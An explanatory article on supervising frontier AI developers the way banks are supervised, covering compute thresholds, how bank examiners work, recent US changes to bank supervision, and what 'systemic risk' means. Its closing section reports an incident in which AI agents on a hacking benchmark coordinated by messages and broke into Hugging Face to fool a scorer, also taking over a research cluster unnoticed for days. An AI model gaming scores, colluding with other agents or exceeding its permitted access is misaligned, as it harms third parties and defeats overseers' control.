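# Bank-style supervision of frontier AI, and compute thresholds for deciding what to supervise

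## The two questions, and the terms needed to follow them

Bank-style supervision of frontier AI is a proposal for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governments write rules for large banks and, unlike at most other businesses, also station examiners inside them. These examiners see confidential records and can press for changes before anyone has broken a law. Some scholars, officials and AI company leaders want similar supervision for developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

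The first question is whether the method would suit those companies. Banks and AI developers do damage in different ways, and officials have had far longer to learn what a failing bank looks like than what a dangerous model looks like. The second question is whom to supervise. Many companies and universities train AI models, most of them small, and a law needs a test to pick out the few that warrant an examiner's time. The best-known test so far is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order set its compute threshold, the legal cutoff for this test, at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

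People often answer the two questions together. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that supervision start with the companies developing the most capable systems, and mentions compute as one way to find them. But a government could supervise AI developers and choose them by another test, such as how much they spend. It could also use a compute threshold only to decide who must file reports, which is roughly what the 2023 order did.

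Rule-making means writing general requirements in advance that apply to every firm within their scope. Supervision means that officials oversee particular firms on an ongoing basis, can demand non-public information from them, and have discretion over how to act on it. Supervision is the subject of Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*.

### Foundation, frontier and open-weight models

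A modern AI model is a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. This breadth makes foundation models hard to regulate by purpose, because nobody can list the purposes in advance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that even the developer may not know all of a new model's capabilities when training ends.

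A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. These definitions are relative, which makes them awkward for legislators. A model that led the field in 2024 is well behind the frontier by late 2026, but it is no less capable of harm than when it was released. Whether a law should stop covering such a model depends on whether the concern is known dangers or the unexpected dangers of new capabilities.

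Laws have mostly avoided the word "frontier" and coined their own terms. The 2023 order used the term "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", where "systemic risk" does not have its banking meaning. These categories overlap but are not identical. According to *Legal Considerations*, the difference matters in practice because a company that cannot tell whether a law covers its model may spend money complying unnecessarily, or neglect its duties and be penalized.

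Models also differ in who holds the weights. With a proprietary model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, usually through an app or a connection for other software. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, since the developer may still keep the training data and code private.) The distinction matters for supervision because the developer of a proprietary model can watch how customers use it, add safeguards later or withdraw it, and a supervisor could in principle tell the company to do any of these things. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so a supervisor working through the developer has to act mostly before release.

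### What training compute measures

The word "compute" has two common meanings, the chips and data centres that do calculations and the amount of calculation they do. "Training compute" refers to the amount. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures how fast hardware works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. A slow cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month, and a threshold in FLOP applies equally to both.

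For language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is about 2 operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 per parameter.

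Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 3,000 years for this training run, and 16,000 such chips working together would need about ten weeks. The run's compute is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the American threshold of 10^26, which a run about 2.6 times as large would have reached.

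The formula is an approximation. It assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, as in Llama 3.1 405B. Many other models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these only the active parameters count. The formula also leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that relate the words of a long text to one another. Still, it needs only two numbers, and a developer chooses both before training begins. This is a large part of why compute appeals to lawmakers. A company can know in advance whether its next model will exceed the threshold, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists.

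### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Researchers call the average size of the error the loss. A model with more parameters can store finer patterns, and more training data gives it more patterns to learn. Both require more compute. When developers increase the two together, the loss falls along a smooth curve described by equations known as scaling laws. Developers can use these laws to forecast a large model's loss from a series of small models, which helps explain why companies have been willing to commit so much money to a single training run. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

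A regulator, however, cares about what a model can do, and loss is only a rough guide to that because particular skills can appear abruptly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale.

Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. A test that gives credit only for a perfectly correct answer will show no progress as a model gets gradually closer, then a sudden jump, while a test with partial credit may show steady progress throughout. The usual reply is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since malicious code, for example, either works or doesn't. The dispute may matter less for setting a threshold, because on either view compute predicts a model's average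 error much better than it predicts the point at which the model acquires a specific dangerous skill.

The link between compute and capability also depends on training methods. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Ranking models by compute is therefore most informative when they are about the same age.

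Two further kinds of computation complicate the count. The first is training that comes after pre-training, the long initial stage on broad data. Developers refine the pre-trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. This omission did little harm around 2024, when the later stages took far less compute than pre-training, but it can now be serious because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. There is no agreed standard on what to include, so whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on the method of counting. The EU's AI Act counts everything a developer does before release to enhance the model, including fine-tuning and generating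 artificial training data.

The second is computation at the time of use, or inference. Answering one question takes very little computation compared with training, but the total adds up. By the same reasoning as before, processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter in inference, against 6 in training. Inference compute therefore equals training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 47 trillion tokens, which a service with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly reach. Inference can also raise a model's capability without adding to its training compute. A model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or many copies of a model that share a task, can solve problems that a quick single attempt would not.

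### A different subject with a similar name

Bank regulators also examine how banks use AI. In that work they supervise the bank, and the company that built the AI model is one of the bank's suppliers. Examiners assess whether the bank's reliance on the model could cause losses, harm customers or leave the bank unable to operate.

Titles are a poor guide to a document's subject. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) discusses the tools that examiners can apply to AI systems inside banks. The word "model" can also mislead. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting loan losses. A footnote excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that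 carry out tasks on their own, because both are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, covers newer systems in a separate framework for its examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) deals with banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, in activities such as lending decisions, payments and fraud detection.

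*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption. The officials were worried about cyberattacks and about AI agents acting against instructions. Such trouble may be caused by how a developer trained or released its model, but the regulators were questioning the banks. Supervising AI developers would mean asking the companies that train the models similar questions.

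### From the 2023 order to autumn 2026

Compute thresholds entered law first. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act, which set a lower threshold, in June 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

The idea of supervising AI developers like banks drew much wider attention in autumn 2026, after a summer of incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, on their own initiative. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the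 concern these events caused in Washington. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for every frontier developer to admit "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent.

Specialists in banking law soon disputed the comparison. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or limit its growth, while the evaluators in Amodei's plan could only investigate and report. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the remarks from CNBC in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic. He also proposed legislation that would include them alongside mandatory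 risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the speed of AI development.

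## How bank supervision works

A very large American bank answers to several supervisors. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the holding company, which owns the bank and its sister businesses. The OCC supervises the bank itself if it has a national charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures the bank's deposits and directly supervises many smaller banks.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest public account of supervisors' daily work. It was written by staff of the New York Fed, the regional branch that oversees most of Wall Street, and draws on conversations with supervisors there and on internal records of staff time and findings up to 2014. Some details have changed since then, and regulators narrowed supervision in 2025 and 2026, but advocates of AI supervision still describe roughly the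 older system.

### What examiners may see

Federal law lets OCC examiners examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gives the Fed authority to collect information from the parent company. Examiners don't need to suspect wrongdoing first. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the Fed's teams can ask for any report or data the firm produces, and in practice they also have access to its internal reporting systems. Congress has removed one common reason for withholding documents by letting a bank that gives a supervisor a legally privileged document keep the privilege against everyone else.

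Supervisors use this access mainly to judge how well the bank manages its risks. The bank's managers remain responsible for finding and controlling those risks. If a bank is lending heavily to property developers, examiners would normally let the bank choose which developers get loans, but they would ask whether it has set a limit on such lending, who can waive the limit, whether the internal auditors check compliance, and whether the board hears about breaches. They might also check a sample of loans to see if staff follow the written policy.

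An important exception to this focus on process is the bank's financial strength, which the Fed assesses for itself. It looks above all at capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the cash the bank can raise quickly). A bank with excellent procedures but too little capital would still be in trouble with its supervisor.

### The team and its plan

Each of the largest firms has its own team of supervisors. In 2014 the New York Fed had teams for nine banking groups and three other financial companies. The teams had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, joined on long assignments from other departments and added an average of 9 people per team. So about twenty people might supervise a bank with 200,000 employees, which is one reason they rely so much on the bank's own reports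 and auditors.

A senior officer leads each team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Financial analysts follow earnings, capital and liquidity. Other members study particular lines of business, or functions such as pay and governance. The Fed requires team members to leave the team within five years, partly to keep them from adopting the bank's point of view. Team leaders at the largest firms have stayed 2.3 years on average.

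The year starts with an assessment of the main risks facing the bank, given its businesses, strategy and financial condition. The senior officer uses this assessment to write a supervision plan, which sets out the topics the team will examine in depth, those it will only monitor, and the time it will spend on projects covering several banks. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System sets the final priorities and reviews the plan with the team twice a year. The bank never sees the plan. There is usually more work than the staff can do, and a good plan leaves some time free for surprises.

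### Reports and meetings

Supervisors spend most days on what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. The bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its businesses, risks and internal controls. Supervisors take particular interest in the reports that the bank's managers and directors receive, because these show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision. Supervisors can't study everything closely, so they look mainly for changes.

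Supervisors also meet with bank staff to learn what the reports leave out. The supervisory team's financial analysts meet with the chief financial officer, its business specialists with the heads of the businesses they follow, and its risk specialists with the internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Some meetings have a fixed agenda, but in open-ended ones a supervisor may ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Team members often ask several people the same question because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

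Supervisors can do all of this from outside the bank's offices. The OCC has long stationed resident examiners at the largest national banks. New York Fed teams also used to work mostly at the banks, spending roughly 90 percent of their hours on site until about 2013. By 2014 the share had dropped to about 55 percent, as the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own offices. Remote access to the banks' systems had become easy, and managers thought supervisors who sat together would share more information and stay more independent.

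In Britain, supervisors at the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England responsible for banks' soundness, work mostly from their own offices and visit firms for meetings and reviews. They can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert. In both countries, the essentials are the right to information and a team that knows the firm. Working inside the bank makes casual conversation easier but leaves supervisors somewhat less detached from the people they supervise.

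### Examinations of one bank and of many

When monitoring turns up something worrying, the team can hold extra meetings, request special data and test some transactions, which the Fed calls enhanced continuous monitoring. Alternatively, it can open a formal examination. The work may be almost identical, but an examination has more stages. The team sends the bank a letter announcing the examination, writes a memo on its scope and the questions to answer, carries out the tests, records its conclusions, presents them to the bank in a closing meeting and issues a written report. Senior staff review each stage. Teams often prefer the informal route because it is faster.

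In a "horizontal" examination, supervisors ask several banks the same questions at once. This can reveal that one bank's controls are much weaker than its competitors', or that many banks have taken on the same risk, which a team assigned to a single bank could easily miss. The Fed runs large annual programmes of this kind, including stress tests. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that about half of the teams' work concerned a single firm and the rest covered several.

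### From findings to enforcement

Supervision usually results in a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding that describes a weakness and gives the bank a deadline for fixing it. Supervisors issue "matters requiring immediate attention" (MRIAs) for more urgent problems. The bank normally draws up a plan, and supervisors review it and check that the bank carries it out.

If the bank does too little, or if the problem was serious from the start, the Fed can use stronger measures. It can negotiate a confidential agreement, which often restricts what the bank may do until it fixes the problem. Formal actions are more severe and include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. A bank that breaches a formal action may have to limit its growth or sell part of its business. Supervisors can take a severe measure without trying milder ones first.

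By law, a regulator may issue a cease-and-desist order when a bank engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or when the regulator has reasonable cause to believe the bank is about to do so. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks could survive. Because supervisors have these powers, they seldom need to use them. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 matters requiring attention (MRAs) and 160 matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs), but only about 20 confidential agreements and 20 formal actions. The MRAs that were closed had been open for 1.4 years on average, and about 660 MRAs were still open at the end of the period, or some 55 per firm.

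The public sees very little of this. The Fed publishes most formal actions but keeps MRAs, MRIAs and the milder agreements confidential, and banks may not publish them without permission. Secrecy encourages managers to be candid and avoids alarming depositors, who might start a run on news of a bad report. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether supervisors are missing problems or pestering banks about trivial ones. According to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), the OCC did not publish even its internal manual on MRAs until August 2026.

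### The rating, and who pays

Once a year the team uses what it has learned to propose grades for the firm, and writes down its reasons. The senior committee considers all the largest firms together to keep the grades consistent. In the system that Eisenbach and colleagues describe, a holding company received an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, based on grades for risk management, financial condition and other components. The overall grade was generally not a simple average of these, so setting it required judgement.

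Since 2019 the Fed has instead given large holding companies three ratings, for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The banks they own receive another rating, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Like findings, ratings are confidential. A poorly rated company may be unable to make acquisitions or enter new lines of business.

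Banks pay much of the cost of their own supervision. The OCC charges the banks it supervises fees based largely on their assets and receives no annual appropriation from Congress. The FDIC is funded mainly by deposit insurance premiums. The Fed is funded chiefly by interest on the securities it owns, but it must charge the largest holding companies for the cost of supervising them. British banks also pay fees to their supervisor. This kind of funding protects supervisors from yearly budget fights, though it leaves them financially dependent on the industry they oversee.

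### How US regulators narrowed supervision in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Michelle Bowman, whom President Trump had chosen as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, began to change what examiners look for. An internal memo, Aiken and Williams's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025), went to staff in October, and the Federal Reserve (2025) published it in November. A longer version, Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), replaced it in April 2026. It instructs examiners to prioritize "material financial risks" and not to focus too much on procedures and documentation that pose no such risk.

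The OCC and the FDIC went further and wrote a similar approach into a binding regulation, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026). It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). No regulation had defined "unsafe or unsound practice" before. The Fed did not join the rule, though Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) describes its standards as comparable. Both approaches set a lower bar for a finding than for enforcement:

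| | To issue an MRA over a bank's soundness | To take enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | A significant probability of significant harm to the bank's financial condition, or significant harm already | An "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, meaning substantially more than normal or significant, or abnormal harm already |
| OCC and FDIC | Imprudent conduct that one could reasonably expect to cause material financial harm to the bank, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, in current or foreseeable conditions; or material harm already | Imprudent conduct that is likely, and not merely possible, to have those effects; or material harm already |

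The OCC and the FDIC may also issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for a violation of banking law. They declined to define "likely" with a percentage or a time limit. They define financial harm as damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The standard is lower for riskier banks. When a weakness does not meet the standard, examiners can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Managers need not show the observation to the board, according to the OCC's bulletin on the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

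In the older system, examiners paid close attention to whether a repair would last before they closed a finding. Guynn and Williams tell examiners not to test this. Examiners should normally accept the internal auditors' confirmation that the bank has fixed the problem, close the finding promptly, and issue a new one if the repair fails. Horizontal reviews of the largest banks were once a large part of the work, but a senior official must now decide that the benefits of a review outweigh its costs. If a bank finds a weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will generally record an observation instead of an MRA. Banks can also report examiners who depart from the principles.

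The Fed is also changing how it rates banks. In November 2025 it decided that a large holding company could still count as "well managed" if one of its three grades fell in the milder of two deficient categories. Previously, one deficient grade was enough to lose that status. Guynn and Williams also bar examiners from giving management more weight than the other components in an overall rating. CAMELS has changed little since 1979, and the Fed is revising it to rely more on objective measures, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight*.

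The Fed has been shrinking and reorganising its supervisory staff at the same time. News agencies reported in October 2025 that Bowman planned to cut the Washington supervision division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. A year later, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) described plans to organise supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

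The argument for these changes is that examiners had been looking at the wrong things. Bowman told Congress in June 2026 that a review of outstanding MRAs had found many that concerned procedure or documentation rather than threats to soundness, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026). Starling Insights also reported that in an earlier speech she said the old approach had distracted examiners and managers from the risks that sank Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Supporters of the OCC and FDIC rule also argued that examiners had been using confidential findings to impose requirements, bank by bank, that regulators should have proposed openly as rules. A clear standard also gives a bank something to cite when it thinks an examiner is wrong.

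Opponents of the rule answered that by the time harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. They also feared that examiners could not act on dangers that are unlikely but very costly. Some argued that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and that a bank may neglect its controls if it knows examiners care mostly about its finances. Others objected that the rule covers risks to individual banks but not to the financial system. Fed Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, warned in November 2025 against weakening supervision.

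The OCC and FDIC replied that examiners can still make observations about weak procedures, and can issue an MRA when the weakness meets the new standard. The agencies said that critics had not demonstrated the link between procedures and later losses, and that their own supervisory experience did not support it. Bowman has also said that the new focus "does not mean neglecting nonfinancial risk" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*).

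Neither side has very good evidence. The Fed's review shows that examiners wrote many findings about paperwork, which is a fair reason to worry about their priorities, but it doesn't show how many of those findings prevented a loss. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the findings with what later happened at each bank, and outsiders can rarely do this because the findings are secret.

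The new tests depend on harm to the bank's own finances or to the insurance fund. A similar test for AI might give a supervisor no grounds to intervene if a highly profitable developer were preparing to release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. The older practice, which American regulators have just cut back, seems a closer fit for AI because examiners could require a firm to repair weak controls before anyone could show that a loss was likely.

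## What makes a risk systemic, in banking and in AI

The complaint that the OCC and FDIC rule leaves out the financial system rests on the distinction between microprudential oversight, which concerns the soundness of individual banks, and macroprudential oversight, which concerns the stability of the whole sector. In banking, a risk is systemic if trouble could spread until the financial system stops working and people cannot access their deposits, borrow or make payments. People who write about AI often use "systemic" to mean something else.

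### How trouble spreads between banks

A bank buys most of its assets with borrowed money. If it has $8 of capital for every $100 of assets, losing more than $8 of each $100 leaves it unable to repay everyone. Depositors can usually demand their money at once, while the bank's borrowers take years to repay their loans.

This makes banks vulnerable to runs. A depositor who suspects trouble has a reason to withdraw before everyone else does, and even a sound bank may fail if it cannot sell its loans fast enough to pay everyone who withdraws. Runs can also spread from one bank to another. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, uninsured depositors fled other banks too, as Michael Hsu, acting head of the OCC at the time, recalled in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025).

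Banks also lend to one another, so a bank that defaults passes a loss to its lenders, which may then default on their own debts. Even banks that have no dealings with each other can harm each other through forced sales. When a bank needs cash or capital quickly, it sells assets, which lowers their price and causes losses for every other owner.

All of this is worse when many banks have made the same bet, because the same bad news hits them all at once and leaves few healthy buyers. Hsu wrote that before 2008, markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA, the top credit rating, as about equally safe, whether it was ordinary company debt or a complicated bundle of mortgages. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) says that nobody had an overview of the market for such bundles when the crisis came.

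### Ten banks that each look sound

Ten identical hypothetical banks each hold $60 billion of loans and $40 billion of the same mortgage bonds, for total assets of $100 billion. Each owes $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital, or 8 percent of assets. The regulator requires at least 5 percent, so each bank looks comfortably capitalized.

The bonds now lose 10 percent of their value. Suppose first that only one bank owns them. It loses $4 billion and has $4 billion of capital left against $96 billion of assets, or 4.2 percent. To get back to 5 percent, it plans to sell $16 billion of bonds and repay debt with the money. If a sale of that size lowers the price by 1 percent, the bank loses a little more and has to sell a little more. It survives, but with its capital down to about $3.5 billion and its assets down to about $71 billion.

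But all ten banks own the bonds, so together they try to sell $160 billion. If the effect on the price grows in proportion, the price drops by another 10 percent. Each bank's bonds were worth $36 billion after the first fall, so each bank loses a further $3.6 billion and has $0.4 billion of capital left. The banks are still far below the requirement and need to keep selling, and a further fall of just over 2 percent would wipe out their remaining capital. A bank that had lent $1 billion to one of the others and got back less than $600 million would already be insolvent. Depositors would probably withdraw their money before they knew which bank that was.

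An examiner at any one of these banks would have found plenty of capital, and a test of a 10 percent fall in the bonds' price would have shown that the bank could survive. But that bank's books would not have shown the important fact that nine other banks owned the same bonds.

### What the EU AI Act means by the phrase

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. (The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.) The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights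 or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products built on it and the people who use them.

The definition does not require trouble at one developer to spread to another, so a single model could meet it even if its developer had no competitors. The developer may not need many customers either, because a model's capabilities can be enough under the AI Act. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) contrasts the Act with the EU's law on online platforms, which uses the number of users to decide which platforms have the strictest duties.

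Palumbo notes that in other fields systemic risk means cascading failures among connected parts, and that nobody has a comparable theory of how AI models damage society as a connected whole. Without such a theory, companies cannot assess the risk consistently. The EU's broad wording lets officials respond to harms that legislators did not foresee, but it gives them no measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio for judging how serious a given risk is.

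### Three things the word can mean for AI

People sometimes call an AI risk systemic because one model could do enormous harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks on its own. This is the core of the EU's definition. Such a risk is more like the risk from a dam or a chemical plant, and has little in common with systemic risk in banking. The danger is in one place, where a good enough inspection could find it.

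"Systemic" can also refer to dependence on one model or supplier. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, its failure affects all of them. Banks depend in a similar way on payment networks and clearing houses, the firms that stand between the two sides of a trade. This only partly resembles a banking crisis, because a business that loses its AI model does not necessarily harm others. But if the businesses are banks, trouble can spread from one to another through the usual kinds of financial contagion.

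"Systemic" can also refer to similar weaknesses building up across developers, which is the closest match to banks making the same bet. AI companies use similar training methods and often the same tests, so if one company misses a flaw, its competitors may well miss it too. A supervisor who compared developers only with each other would find nothing unusual if they all shared the flaw. Proposals for macroprudential oversight of AI depend mainly on this meaning.

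There is some evidence of shared weaknesses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. But these cases don't show that a failure at one company would set off failures at others. AI has no obvious counterpart to the forced sale, since one company's model does not become more dangerous when another's misbehaves. The closest counterpart may be competition, because a developer that cuts its testing short to release a model sooner puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Amodei warns of such a race to the bottom, though this pressure works over months, whereas a bank run can be over in days.

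### What "unpredictable" means

AI risks can be unpredictable because developers discover some of a model's capabilities, such as finding security flaws, only by testing it after training, and they may not think of every test.

A model may also behave differently than it did in tests when it has more time, other tools or contact with other models. Hsu points out that a bank's valuation model can only calculate values, while a generative model can produce outputs far beyond anything its makers specified. The standard methods for validating bank models therefore don't apply to generative models.

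In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that this uncertainty is a reason to regulate. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that is rare, has an extreme impact and seems predictable only in hindsight. Kolt expects AI to cause such events because its capabilities can emerge without warning, and thinks the market is unlikely to prevent them because the harm would be spread across society rather than borne by developers. Kolt wants regulators to practise "algorithmic preparedness", which has five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. The article criticised the EU's proposals for concentrating on immediate risks. The final Act, adopted soon after the article came out, partly addressed this criticism by including rules on systemic risk.

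Calling an AI disaster a "black swan" may overstate how surprising it would be. Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a black swan but acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objected to calling it one. Researchers have likewise been warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons for years. Regulators can prepare for these dangers even though nobody can predict the timing and the details.

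Banking crises are hard to predict too. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the worst of them as "unknown-unknowns" and cite data showing that a typical rich country has one in about one year out of 43. But they say every crisis grows out of the same basic vulnerabilities, such as heavy borrowing, a rush for safety and poor information about who owns what. A bank supervisor can look for these without knowing what will set off the next crisis. Nobody has an equally well-tested list for AI developers, which is a more serious gap than being unable to predict when a crisis will happen.

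In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) use "systemic" to describe the regulation. They argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology as well as its particular applications, such as hiring software or medical devices. In a summary of the article, Arbel cites the chance of rapid, unexpected advances and the problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Arbel and colleagues favour oversight before harm occurs, alongside lawsuits and international agreements.

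The argument is a good reason to look at developers as well as the businesses that use their models, because a medical device regulator, for example, will not check for a model's hacking skills. But the argument doesn't depend on contagion, so it is not evidence that AI developers resemble banks. For harms tied to one use, such as bias in lending, the existing regulator of that use may still be better placed to act.

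### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and why.

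OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. It intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they believed it would help the group. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack could not have raised their scores, because most of the agents already had the right answer and the further check they were trying to fool did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

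METR did not assess the damage, which was small by the companies' own accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models and was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

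This was not a systemic event by the banking definition, because it involved one developer and one main victim, and no other company failed as a result. But there was a kind of contagion among the agents. METR examined 533 agents that were using the message board when the attack began and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. OpenAI listed the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals as one of the causes. This contagion took place on one company's computers, where a single supervisor could in principle have noticed it. An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what the agents' messages meant.

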